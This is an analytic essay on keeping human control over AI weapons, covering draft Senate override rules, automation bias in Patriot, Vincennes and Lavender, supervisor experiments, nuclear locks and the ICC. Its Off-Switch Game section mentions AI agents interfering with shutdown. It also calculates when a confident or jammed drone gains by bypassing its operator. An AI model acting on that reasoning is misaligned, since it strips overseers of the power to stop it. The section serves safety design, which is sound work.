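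The best-known case of such judgment occurred in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow, and by one crew member's account the captain thought that war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, is usually credited with talking him out of it.

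The captain was also reinterpreting the situation, and he nearly made a disastrous mistake. Judgment is useful when contact fails, but no one outside can check it until contact returns. Until there is good evidence that AI agents can reliably do what the lieutenant does, a machine without a communications link should choose only among less violent options, such as waiting or returning home.

### The Senate committee's list

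The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 defence bill contains override requirements and would keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). A motion to begin debating the bill in the full Senate failed on July 14. It needed 60 votes, and LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists 50 in favour and 46 against.

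The bill would require commanders to have "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Liang lists the features a weapon would need, apart from a general duty to comply with the law. The table shows how they apply to the ten missiles and the drone hunting for launchers.

| Required feature | Ten missiles approaching a ship | A drone 300 kilometres away |
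|---|---|---|
| Supervision by an operator | Works for the attack as a whole, but hardly for each missile | Works only while the link does |
| A way to intervene or terminate | The console can stop the gun at once, but a wrong stop may lose the ship | Needs a link, so without one only the limits set before launch apply |
| Fail-safe manual control | Possible, but too slow against ten missiles | Impossible if jamming has cut the only link |
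| Adequate monitoring data | Easy to supply, but hard to read in two seconds | A still picture may get through when video does not |
| Records of target selection | Stay on the ship | Burn with the drone unless it sends them first |

Manual control is the weakest item on the list. Part of the committee's text comes from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that would require manual control when a system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack". A distant pilot is least likely to have a link at those times. A second, separate link would help. Without one, the drone can only fall back on automatic behaviour, which is a fail-safe but leaves nobody in control.

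Under Kelly's bill, these duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". The second phrase could undo much of the supervision requirement, because a company could design a drone without a radio and then argue that supervision is not appropriate for that design. The bill's testing rules are stronger. Before the Pentagon fields a weapon that can select and engage targets without supervision, an independent team would have to attack it with jamming, false signals and other tricks under realistic conditions. Operators would also have to take regular tests in identifying targets by hand, because manual control would be of little use if they lacked this skill.

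The committee took most of its language from another bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would require a way to disengage or deactivate any system that shows "unintended or illegal behavior". It would also widen the exemption in Directive 3000.09 for supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks, so most of the rules would not apply to the ship's gun. Kelly's bill protects such defences too, provided human supervision remains part of the design. These exceptions are reasonable given how little time people have to respond to such attacks.

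Under an exception in the Coons-Reed bill, the Pentagon could use a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the defence secretary finds it safer and more reliable for its purpose than the supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the defence committees in Congress, and any one of them could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. The comparison favours autonomy wherever jamming is heavy, because a supervised drone that keeps losing its link is unreliable. A drone that doesn't need a link will look better, even if it makes more mistakes about targets. The test would be fairer if the secretary had to show separately that the unsupervised drone was at least as safe for civilians.

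The committee's bill would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which could be one of its most useful provisions. When an override works, the result is a near miss that outsiders never hear about, so without such a record nobody can tell how often overrides prevent a disaster.

### The off-switch game

The description so far assumes that the machine will not interfere with its off switch. That assumption is safe for a ship's gun, but some AI agents have interfered with monitoring or shutdown, and armed forces want agents that plan and carry out missions.

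*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyzes when a machine would benefit from letting a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no wish to survive, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. The proposed solution is to give the machine the goal of doing what is best for the person but leave it uncertain about what that is.

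In the game, the machine moves first. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The action is worth U to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

Suppose a drone is considering an attack on a building. It estimates a 70 percent chance that the building is a command post, which makes the attack worth 10 points, and a 30 percent chance that it is a shelter, which makes the attack worth −20. The person can tell which it is.

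| The drone's choice | Command post (70%) | Shelter (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at once | 10 | −20 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 10, because the person allows it | 0, because the person stops it | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

Waiting is worth 6 points more than attacking at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the machine's other choices. It is strictly better whenever, by the machine's own estimate, the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps because the person's decision gives the drone information about the attack. If the person stops the drone, it learns that the attack was a bad idea, and avoiding bad attacks was already part of its goal.

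If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 7 × (1 − e) − 6 × e, or 7 − 13e. This is more than 1 as long as e is below about 46 percent, so a drone this uncertain gains by asking even someone who is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

A confident drone has much less reason to wait for its operator. If it puts the chance of a command post at 99 percent, then by its estimate attacking at once is worth 9.7 points and waiting for a perfect person is worth 9.9. If the person is wrong just 5 percent of the time, waiting is worth only about 9.4, so the drone does better to bypass its operator. A drone that is completely certain has a reason to bypass anyone who ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch.

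A machine's confidence is safe only if it is justified. If the true odds are still 70 to 30, the overconfident drone gets 1 point per attack on average, when it could have had more than 6 by checking with the same imperfect operator. Its own estimates will not reveal this loss. Designers cannot solve the problem by making the machine uncertain about everything, either, because a machine with too little confidence cannot identify which actions are worth proposing, and the loss grows with the number of actions available.

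The result also depends on the model of human error. The original paper assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, which may not hold for a tired officer with ninety seconds to decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of machine beliefs and human errors, and finds that the machine's choice depends on five statistics. An operator may also know less than the machine, a situation that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models. If the operator sees only a roof and has to guess, e is 50 percent, waiting is worth 0.5 points, and even the uncertain drone would attack at once.

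The basic game assumes that the person is the machine's only source of information about what the person wants. If there are other sources, the machine might disable the switch, gather information from them and then decide for itself. The game also leaves out the harm that waiting can do, which is the main problem for the ship. If a delay of 20 seconds would probably lose the ship, a gun that followed the game's reasoning and took the delay into account would fire without asking for approval.

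Jamming has a similar effect. Suppose the confident drone has a perfect operator, but jamming blocks one answer in ten, and no answer means no attack. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 9.9, or about 8.9 points, compared with 9.7 for attacking at once. A drone allowed to act on this calculation will stop requesting approval where jamming is common, which includes most places where armies want to use it. To prevent this, engineers would need to put the approval requirement in a separate circuit that controls the detonator and that the planning software cannot change.

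## How well do people use the power to override?

Even an approval requirement that a drone cannot bypass depends on the person who gives the approval. People accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It leads them to follow bad advice and miss problems the machine did not flag. People also reject advice from machines that are more reliable than they are, a tendency called algorithm aversion.

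A fair test of a supervisor has to count both the wrong proposals they approve and the correct ones they reject. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. An officer who rejects half of the wrong targets and 5 percent of the correct ones approves 905, of which 50 are wrong. The error rate falls from 10 percent to about 5.5 percent, but the officer also rejects 45 correct targets. Armed forces rarely if ever publish these figures for real systems, so the evidence comes from accident inquiries, leaks and experiments.

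### Patriot crews in 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, where an operator must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, where the operator can only veto shots. John Hawley, an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, traces the automatic mode's history in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, so the army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the army came to trust it.

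On the night of March 22, 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists the causes. The computer's criteria for such missiles were broad enough to cover types from around the world, and the descending jet met them. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

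The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on identifying false alarms. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any shot. As Hawley describes, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Some days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare for a possible shot and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. The interceptor flew towards the false track, searched with its own seeker and hit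 an American F-18, killing the pilot.

The crew in the Tornado case could have held fire, but their training discouraged it. The officer at headquarters had an additional safeguard but either did not know or had forgotten how it worked in automatic mode.

Patriot also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, which no unaided crew could have done. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight certain successes and one probable one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same month, so Patriot's two wrongful shots amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties. But because real missiles were so rare, those two shots made up 18 percent of its eleven engagements. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often the system is right when it reports a missile, which can be much less often than its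 overall accuracy suggests. The board recommended giving operators more control.

### The USS Vincennes

The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on July 3, 1988, despite having correct data about it. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), an operator picked up a military identification code, possibly from another aircraft on the ground there, and reported the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The plane did not answer radio warnings. The decision to fire came seven minutes and five seconds after the first detection, and the captain spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

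In the last minute or so, a sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing steadily and recorded it at nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The officer advising the captain on air threats could have read the altitude on his own console, but he passed on the sailor's report without checking it. Navy medical experts suggested that the crew had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously interpret the data to fit that expectation.

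Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, adds a simpler explanation for part of the mistake. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to an American jet far away. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew told him, correctly, that it was descending at 450 knots. The investigators' log supports this account, showing that an operator selected track 4474 when it was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380.

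Writers often use the Vincennes as an example of people trusting a machine too little, but the crew ignored a correct altitude reading and also believed a misleading military code. The official investigation does not support the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner and the crew rejected this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, which was "still a matter for human judgment". The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, which had less advanced equipment, judged the same aircraft to be an airliner. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed the Vincennes had a better picture.

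The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it settled the question. Crowe did want the ship's large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The screens could not show altitude in real time, so anyone checking it had to look at a smaller display.

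### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors about a satellite warning of five American missiles. He judged the warning false, and investigators later blamed it on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Besides doubting that a real attack would be so small, Petrov knew as an engineer that the system was new and had flaws, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. But he later said that he had put the odds of a real attack at about even.

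People probably overstate Petrov's role when they remember him as the man who prevented a nuclear war. His superiors would have decided whether to launch, and Russian officials have since said that a launch would have required confirmation from other sources. Much of the detail also comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. Still, if he had reported the warning as genuine, Soviet leaders would have had to judge a false alarm within a few minutes, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War.

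Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both interpreted their data in light of what they expected an enemy to do. Only Petrov's expectation happened to be right, so "trust your instincts" is a poor rule for operators. Petrov was helped more by understanding how the system could fail and having a second, independent source to compare it with. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had neither the training to recognise a false alarm nor a working link to the wider air picture.

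### The dispute over Lavender

In these accidents, people had seconds or minutes to act because something was approaching. With Israel's Lavender system, the pressure came from the number of targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants (Abraham, 2024, *‘Lavender’*). According to an extract in Longreads (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check the raw intelligence. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

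The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) cites +972's figure of a 10 percent error rate for Lavender. At that rate, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 mistakes. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through the list in under six hours. Checking that the target is male would catch only the women marked by mistake, and would miss a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

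The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny this account. They say that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, that they use no AI system to identify terrorists, and that their rules require analysts to verify each target independently. Elsewhere, the IDF call it "completely false" that such tools select targets autonomously. Fortune (2024) noted that +972's sources were anonymous and said it could not verify their claims.

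The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) calls them "at least partially consonant" and asks what happens after the machine's initial assessment. An army can require independent checks while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on them. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the problem was how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If so, slower checks by individual officers would not have been enough, because the mistakes resulted from a threshold their superiors had set.

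Neither side has published records that would settle the matter. The error rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often analysts were wrong when they worked without Lavender.

### The nine-country experiment

Unlike accident inquiries, experiments can control factors such as whether the machine's advice is right. The largest experiment on this subject, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

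In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by looking at its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real ones, with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was correct.

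Participants with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after its advice. They did so 25 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Participants who did better in the practice rounds also changed their answers less often. Those who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

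These figures measure how often people changed their minds, not how often they were wrong to do so. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing loses almost nothing by following advice. Background in AI explained very little of the variation between people. The result is therefore more useful as evidence that a little knowledge tends to make people overconfident than as a guide to which soldiers should supervise a weapon.

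### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the wrong answer when the AI was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
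| Changed their answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the civilians. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the civilians barely did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference.

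The experiment can't show that, as they acknowledge. Cadets differ from other students in many ways besides training, and they took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. If learning about AI had made the difference, then within each group, people who knew more about it should have made fewer mistakes, but the statistical analysis found no clear effect. The cadets made only 20 of these mistakes in total, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 12 percent.

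Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates how much they distrusted the AI, because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The calculation uses about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total.

### What volunteers can tell us about trained crews

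Surveys like these are good at isolating the effect of one factor, such as believing that a system is well tested, but much worse at predicting how often a real crew will make a mistake.

The aircraft task took place in a short survey with little at stake. The West Point cadets took a median of 12 minutes and earned a bonus worth 0.1 percent of their course points. A Patriot crew may watch a screen for weeks before anything happens, and its members have a commander and comrades and fear for their lives. Crew members also get much of their information from one another. On the Vincennes, a false report spread because officers trusted the colleague who made it.

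The experiments may understate automation bias in real targeting for two reasons. First, the experimental AI was wrong half the time. Armed forces are unlikely to buy a system that inaccurate, and people have less reason to check a better one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Second, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an officer with a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first, which makes independent judgement harder.

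Training could raise or lower the error rate. The cadets did better than civilians, but the Patriot crews were also fully trained, and their training had taught them to trust the machine.

### Are people better off with the machine?

In a study by Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a usually reliable automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out a set of important events, the students using it responded to only 59 percent of them. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 percent of the same events.

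Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a decision closer to the use of force. Participants saw images briefly, decided whether each showed enemies or civilians, and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, even though the researchers had told them the robot could be wrong. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

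Both studies tested what happens when the machine fails, so they are weak evidence of its overall value. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

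This casts doubt on the idea that a human supervisor always makes a weapon safer. If software recognises tanks better than its operator does, an operator who overrules its identification will often be wrong. The operator is more useful for judgements the software makes poorly, such as whether the crew is surrendering or the commander still wants the attack. Armies could divide the work this way, though few of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed resemble combat.

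### Boredom, numbers and habit

General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre after the 2003 accidents, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant under these conditions. Experiments support him. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to find objects in cluttered images, participants missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A better machine makes fewer mistakes, so its supervisor gets less practice at noticing them and probably misses a larger share.

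Supervising many machines at once creates a different problem. Robotics researchers estimate how many one person can handle with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = time a machine can work alone ÷ time it then needs from a person + 1

If a drone can fly for nine minutes alone and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle ten. This works only if the drones need attention at different times. If ten drones reach the target area together and all request approval, the last one waits nine minutes.

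One person can direct a large swarm if the demands are modest. Julie Adams and colleagues (2023) analysed American military exercises in which one commander ran more than 100 drones and ground robots, and estimated that the commander was overloaded only about 3 percent of the time. The commander assigned tasks such as surveying a building, and did not have to judge whether each target was lawful.

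Targeting staffs face a similar pressure. Kahn and colleagues write that, using the Maven software, twenty people in an American army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. An army could assign some of the freed staff to checking targets, or assign them all to proposing more.

The effect of time pressure alone is less clear. In the nine-country study, people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds came last and hid more of the aircraft, so Horowitz and Kahn could not separate the effect of time pressure from those of tiredness and a worse view.

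Habit also changes how people supervise AI agents. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving each action to watching and interrupting. That is sensible for code because a programmer can usually undo a mistake, but a soldier who supervises an armed drone the same way may step in only after it has fired.

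### Training and displays that help

Explaining the machine's reasoning can make people less likely to catch its errors. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. People followed bad advice less often with these designs, but liked them less. If there is time, a targeting program could hide its classification until the officer has looked at the image.

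Displays should also put the most important facts where people are already looking, as Crowe proposed for the Vincennes. They could warn the crew when a spoken report contradicts the sensors, or when a track number has moved to another aircraft. Too many warnings would recreate the problem, because people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

Practice with a machine that fails seems to help people catch its mistakes, though not always. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) trained 24 engineering students to use a diagnostic aid, and let some of them experience its mistakes during training. Those students later checked its advice more thoroughly, but some still followed a wrong diagnosis. After 2003 the US Army added cases like the Tornado and the F-18 to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still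 happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He wanted longer training with harder cases, and crews who stayed in the job long enough to become experts, which the army's routine of moving people between posts made harder.

Armies could also test supervisors during ordinary work. Airport security agencies insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. A targeting unit could mix known mistakes into the software's proposals, along with targets that experts had already confirmed, and count how many of each its officers rejected. The unit would need a reliable way to remove the planted mistakes before any reached a weapon.

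## Why do armed forces, police and states resist outside limits?

Armed forces that test themselves constantly often object when someone outside the chain of command wants to do the testing, publish the results or punish the people responsible for failures. For example, if an outside inspector planted mistakes in a targeting unit's work to see how many its officers missed, the results could reach a newspaper or a court. Police forces and national governments tend to object too. Social scientists have several explanations, which differ on which limits institutions will resist most and what would make them accept those limits.

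### Four explanations

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that government agencies often care more about autonomy than about bigger budgets. They want a job that is clearly theirs, with few rivals and few people who can tell them how to do it. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement, which would have brought him more agents and money but also exposed the agents to bribes and the bureau to scandal.

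Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) treats officers as members of a profession who have expert knowledge, a duty to society and a shared identity, and who set their own standards. Elected leaders decide which wars to fight, and officers decide how to fight them. On this view, officers resist outside review for the same reason a surgeon would object to hospital accountants telling her where to cut. Huntington also expected professional officers to obey lawful orders they disliked, so his theory predicts that they will argue against limits more than they will defy them.

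Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) why states may reject a limit that would leave all of them better off. What one state does to protect itself often makes its neighbours less safe, and a state that keeps to a limit while a rival secretly breaks it could lose a war. Suppose a limit on some weapon is worth 10 points to a state if both sides keep it, and costs the state 50 if the rival cheats. Without the limit, the state gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival cheats, accepting the limit is worthwhile when

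10 × (1 − q) − 50 × q > 0

which means that q has to be below about 17 percent. If inspectors would catch the cheating early enough to cut the loss from 50 points to 10, the state can accept the limit as long as q is below 50 percent. Inspections can therefore make a limit acceptable even between governments that distrust each other. Jervis also thought that states would cooperate more easily when defence is stronger than attack, and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones.

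The least flattering explanation is self-protection. A general or police officer who could lose a job or go to prison because of a review has a reason to oppose it, whether it would help or harm the institution.

| Explanation | What institutions should resist most | When they should give way |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (Wilson) | Any outsider with a say over their main work, even one who cannot punish anybody | When the limit brings them more freedom or resources elsewhere |
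| Professional judgment (Huntington) | Review by people without the training | When fellow professionals do the reviewing |
| Fear of cheating (Jervis) | Limits that they cannot check on a rival | When inspectors would detect cheating in time |
| Self-protection | Powers to dismiss or prosecute individuals | When the penalties disappear or fall on somebody else |

All four can be true at once, so a history is most useful where they predict different things.

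### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Around the end of 1960, members of Congress and a Los Alamos physicist, Harold Agnew, inspected American nuclear weapons at NATO bases in Europe. In the best-known account, they found a foreign pilot in the cockpit of an allied aircraft loaded with live nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. He said he would shoot the pilot if the plane started to leave without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

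Engineers then developed the Permissive Action Link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon inert until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for weapons in Europe in June 1962, although the armed forces had strongly opposed them. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the locks, says the armed forces objected because officers resented the idea that anyone could distrust them and feared that a lock might stop a weapon from working in a war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Engineers had first called the locks "Prescribed Action Links", and reportedly chose "Permissive" because it would annoy the military less.

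The worry about readiness was serious. Feaver (2017), a political scientist, explained in a statement to the Senate that nuclear weapons should always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, but measures that help with one can harm the other. If a president lets lower-ranking commanders use the weapons without asking, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing the leaders, but a confused officer might fire without good reason. Locks help prevent unauthorized use, but if the code does not arrive, commanders can't carry out a lawful order.

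It was also part of a longer struggle over who should hold the weapons. Feaver's *Guarding the guardians* traces American policy on custody from 1945. A civilian agency held the stockpile at first, and the armed forces gradually took it over during the next two decades.

Commanders eventually accepted the locks, partly because locks gave them more freedom to spread their bombs among many bases in a crisis. Dispersed bombs were harder for an enemy to destroy, and the locks kept them under control. This fits Wilson's theory well. Commanders still feared that a code might not arrive in wartime, but the locks now offered the armed forces something they wanted. Self-protection explains little here, because no officer faced prison over a missing lock. Installation remained slow, however. When Greece and Turkey came close to war in 1974, the American defense secretary learned that many weapons in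 the region still had no locks.

### The all-zero launch codes

According to a popular story from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar at Princeton, the launch code for America's nuclear missiles was 00000000 for years. The LessWrong post *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes Blair's 2004 account of telling Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, what had happened to the locks McNamara had ordered for Minuteman missiles. McNamara was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged", and asked who had authorised it.

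The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by quoting the missile's 1973 technical manual, which gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches in the launch centre. The launch checklist included a step for flipping the enable switch but none for entering a different code, so according to Blair the switches stayed at zero during a launch as well.

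Blair's case about the lock is strong. Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, wrote in its own history of 1977 that it needed to remove the enable code from the launch centres. Before then, crews had everything they needed to unlock their missiles, so the lock did not stop them from launching without permission. Two officers still had to turn their keys together, and the zeros had nothing to do with the president's codes or the locks on bombs in Europe. It is less certain who chose the zeros and why, or whether anyone deliberately hid this from McNamara, because the evidence is mostly Blair's word.

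Strategic Air Command made the change in 1977 to save money. It wanted to employ fewer crews, which meant that each crew would be on duty more often, so it decided to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. To replace the sleeping officer's oversight, it installed new panels that worked only with a code that arrived with the launch order. Civilians had wanted a working lock for fifteen years, and they got one when it helped the command with staffing. McNamara had no independent way to check whether the original lock did anything, so he could believe his order had been carried out even if the lock didn't limit the crews.

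### The American law against the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) opened on July 1, 2002, to try people for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. A month later President George W. Bush signed the *American Servicemembers Protection Act of 2002* to protect Americans from prosecution by the court. The law barred American courts and agencies from helping the ICC or sending anyone to it. It kept American troops out of new UN peacekeeping missions unless they were safe from prosecution or the president certified that the national interest justified the risk. It also authorised the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans and certain allies whom the court detained.

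Critics called this the "Hague invasion clause" because the court sits in The Hague. No president has used it. Human Rights Watch's *US Hague Invasion Act Becomes Law* (2002) describes the law as an attempt to intimidate countries that joined the court. Congress also threatened to withdraw military aid from many of them, but repealed that part of the law in 2008.

The American objections had substance. Elsea (2002), in *U.S. Policy Regarding the International Criminal Court*, a briefing for Congress, pairs each objection with the reply from the court's supporters. The main objection is that a treaty cannot bind a country that has not ratified it, yet the ICC can try an American for a crime on a member's territory. Supporters answer that the court tries people, not countries, and that any state may already try foreigners for crimes on its soil. Opponents respond that trying a soldier for carrying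 out official policy in effect puts the policy on trial.

American officials also feared that a prosecutor with no political superior could bring cases for political reasons. But judges must approve any investigation the prosecutor starts alone, and member states can vote to remove the prosecutor. The court can take a case only if the country concerned is unwilling or unable to investigate it genuinely. The United States could therefore keep most cases at home by investigating them itself, but the court would decide whether an investigation was genuine. American negotiators had wanted the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, to decide which cases the court could take. Most countries refused because the five permanent members could then have shielded themselves and their allies.

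The law's exceptions are better evidence of American motives than its slogans. Congress allowed cooperation with special tribunals that the Security Council sets up for a particular war. In 2022 it also let ICC investigators work in the United States on crimes by foreigners in Ukraine. Russia has not joined the court either, so a case against a Russian for a crime in Ukraine depends on the same territorial rule that Congress rejects for Americans. The law's findings also state that senior officials, "no less than" troops, should be free from the risk of prosecution.

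Self-protection explains this pattern best. Jervis's theory explains less, because the court does not limit anyone's weapons. The United States does have more to lose than its rivals, however, because it sends more troops abroad. Huntington's theory explains little, because politicians wrote the law.

Britain, by contrast, joined the International Criminal Court, although it also fights wars abroad. The court's prosecutor spent years examining abuse by British troops in Iraq and found a reasonable basis to believe they had committed war crimes. In 2020 she closed the examination without opening a full investigation, because she could not conclude that Britain had been unwilling to pursue the cases itself. That outcome should reassure governments that fear the court, but will disappoint anyone who hoped it would be a strong outside check.

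The United States has since moved from refusing to cooperate with the court to attacking it. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to take it apart "brick by brick, if necessary". Only the member states can dissolve the court, according to JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026). Washington therefore considered pressing member states, including those that depend on American military protection, to leave, as the Zoryan Institute's *Rubio’s threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail* describes. ABC57's *US sanctions ICC president and senior prosecutor* reports that by August the United States had sanctioned nine of the court's eighteen judges and both deputy prosecutors.

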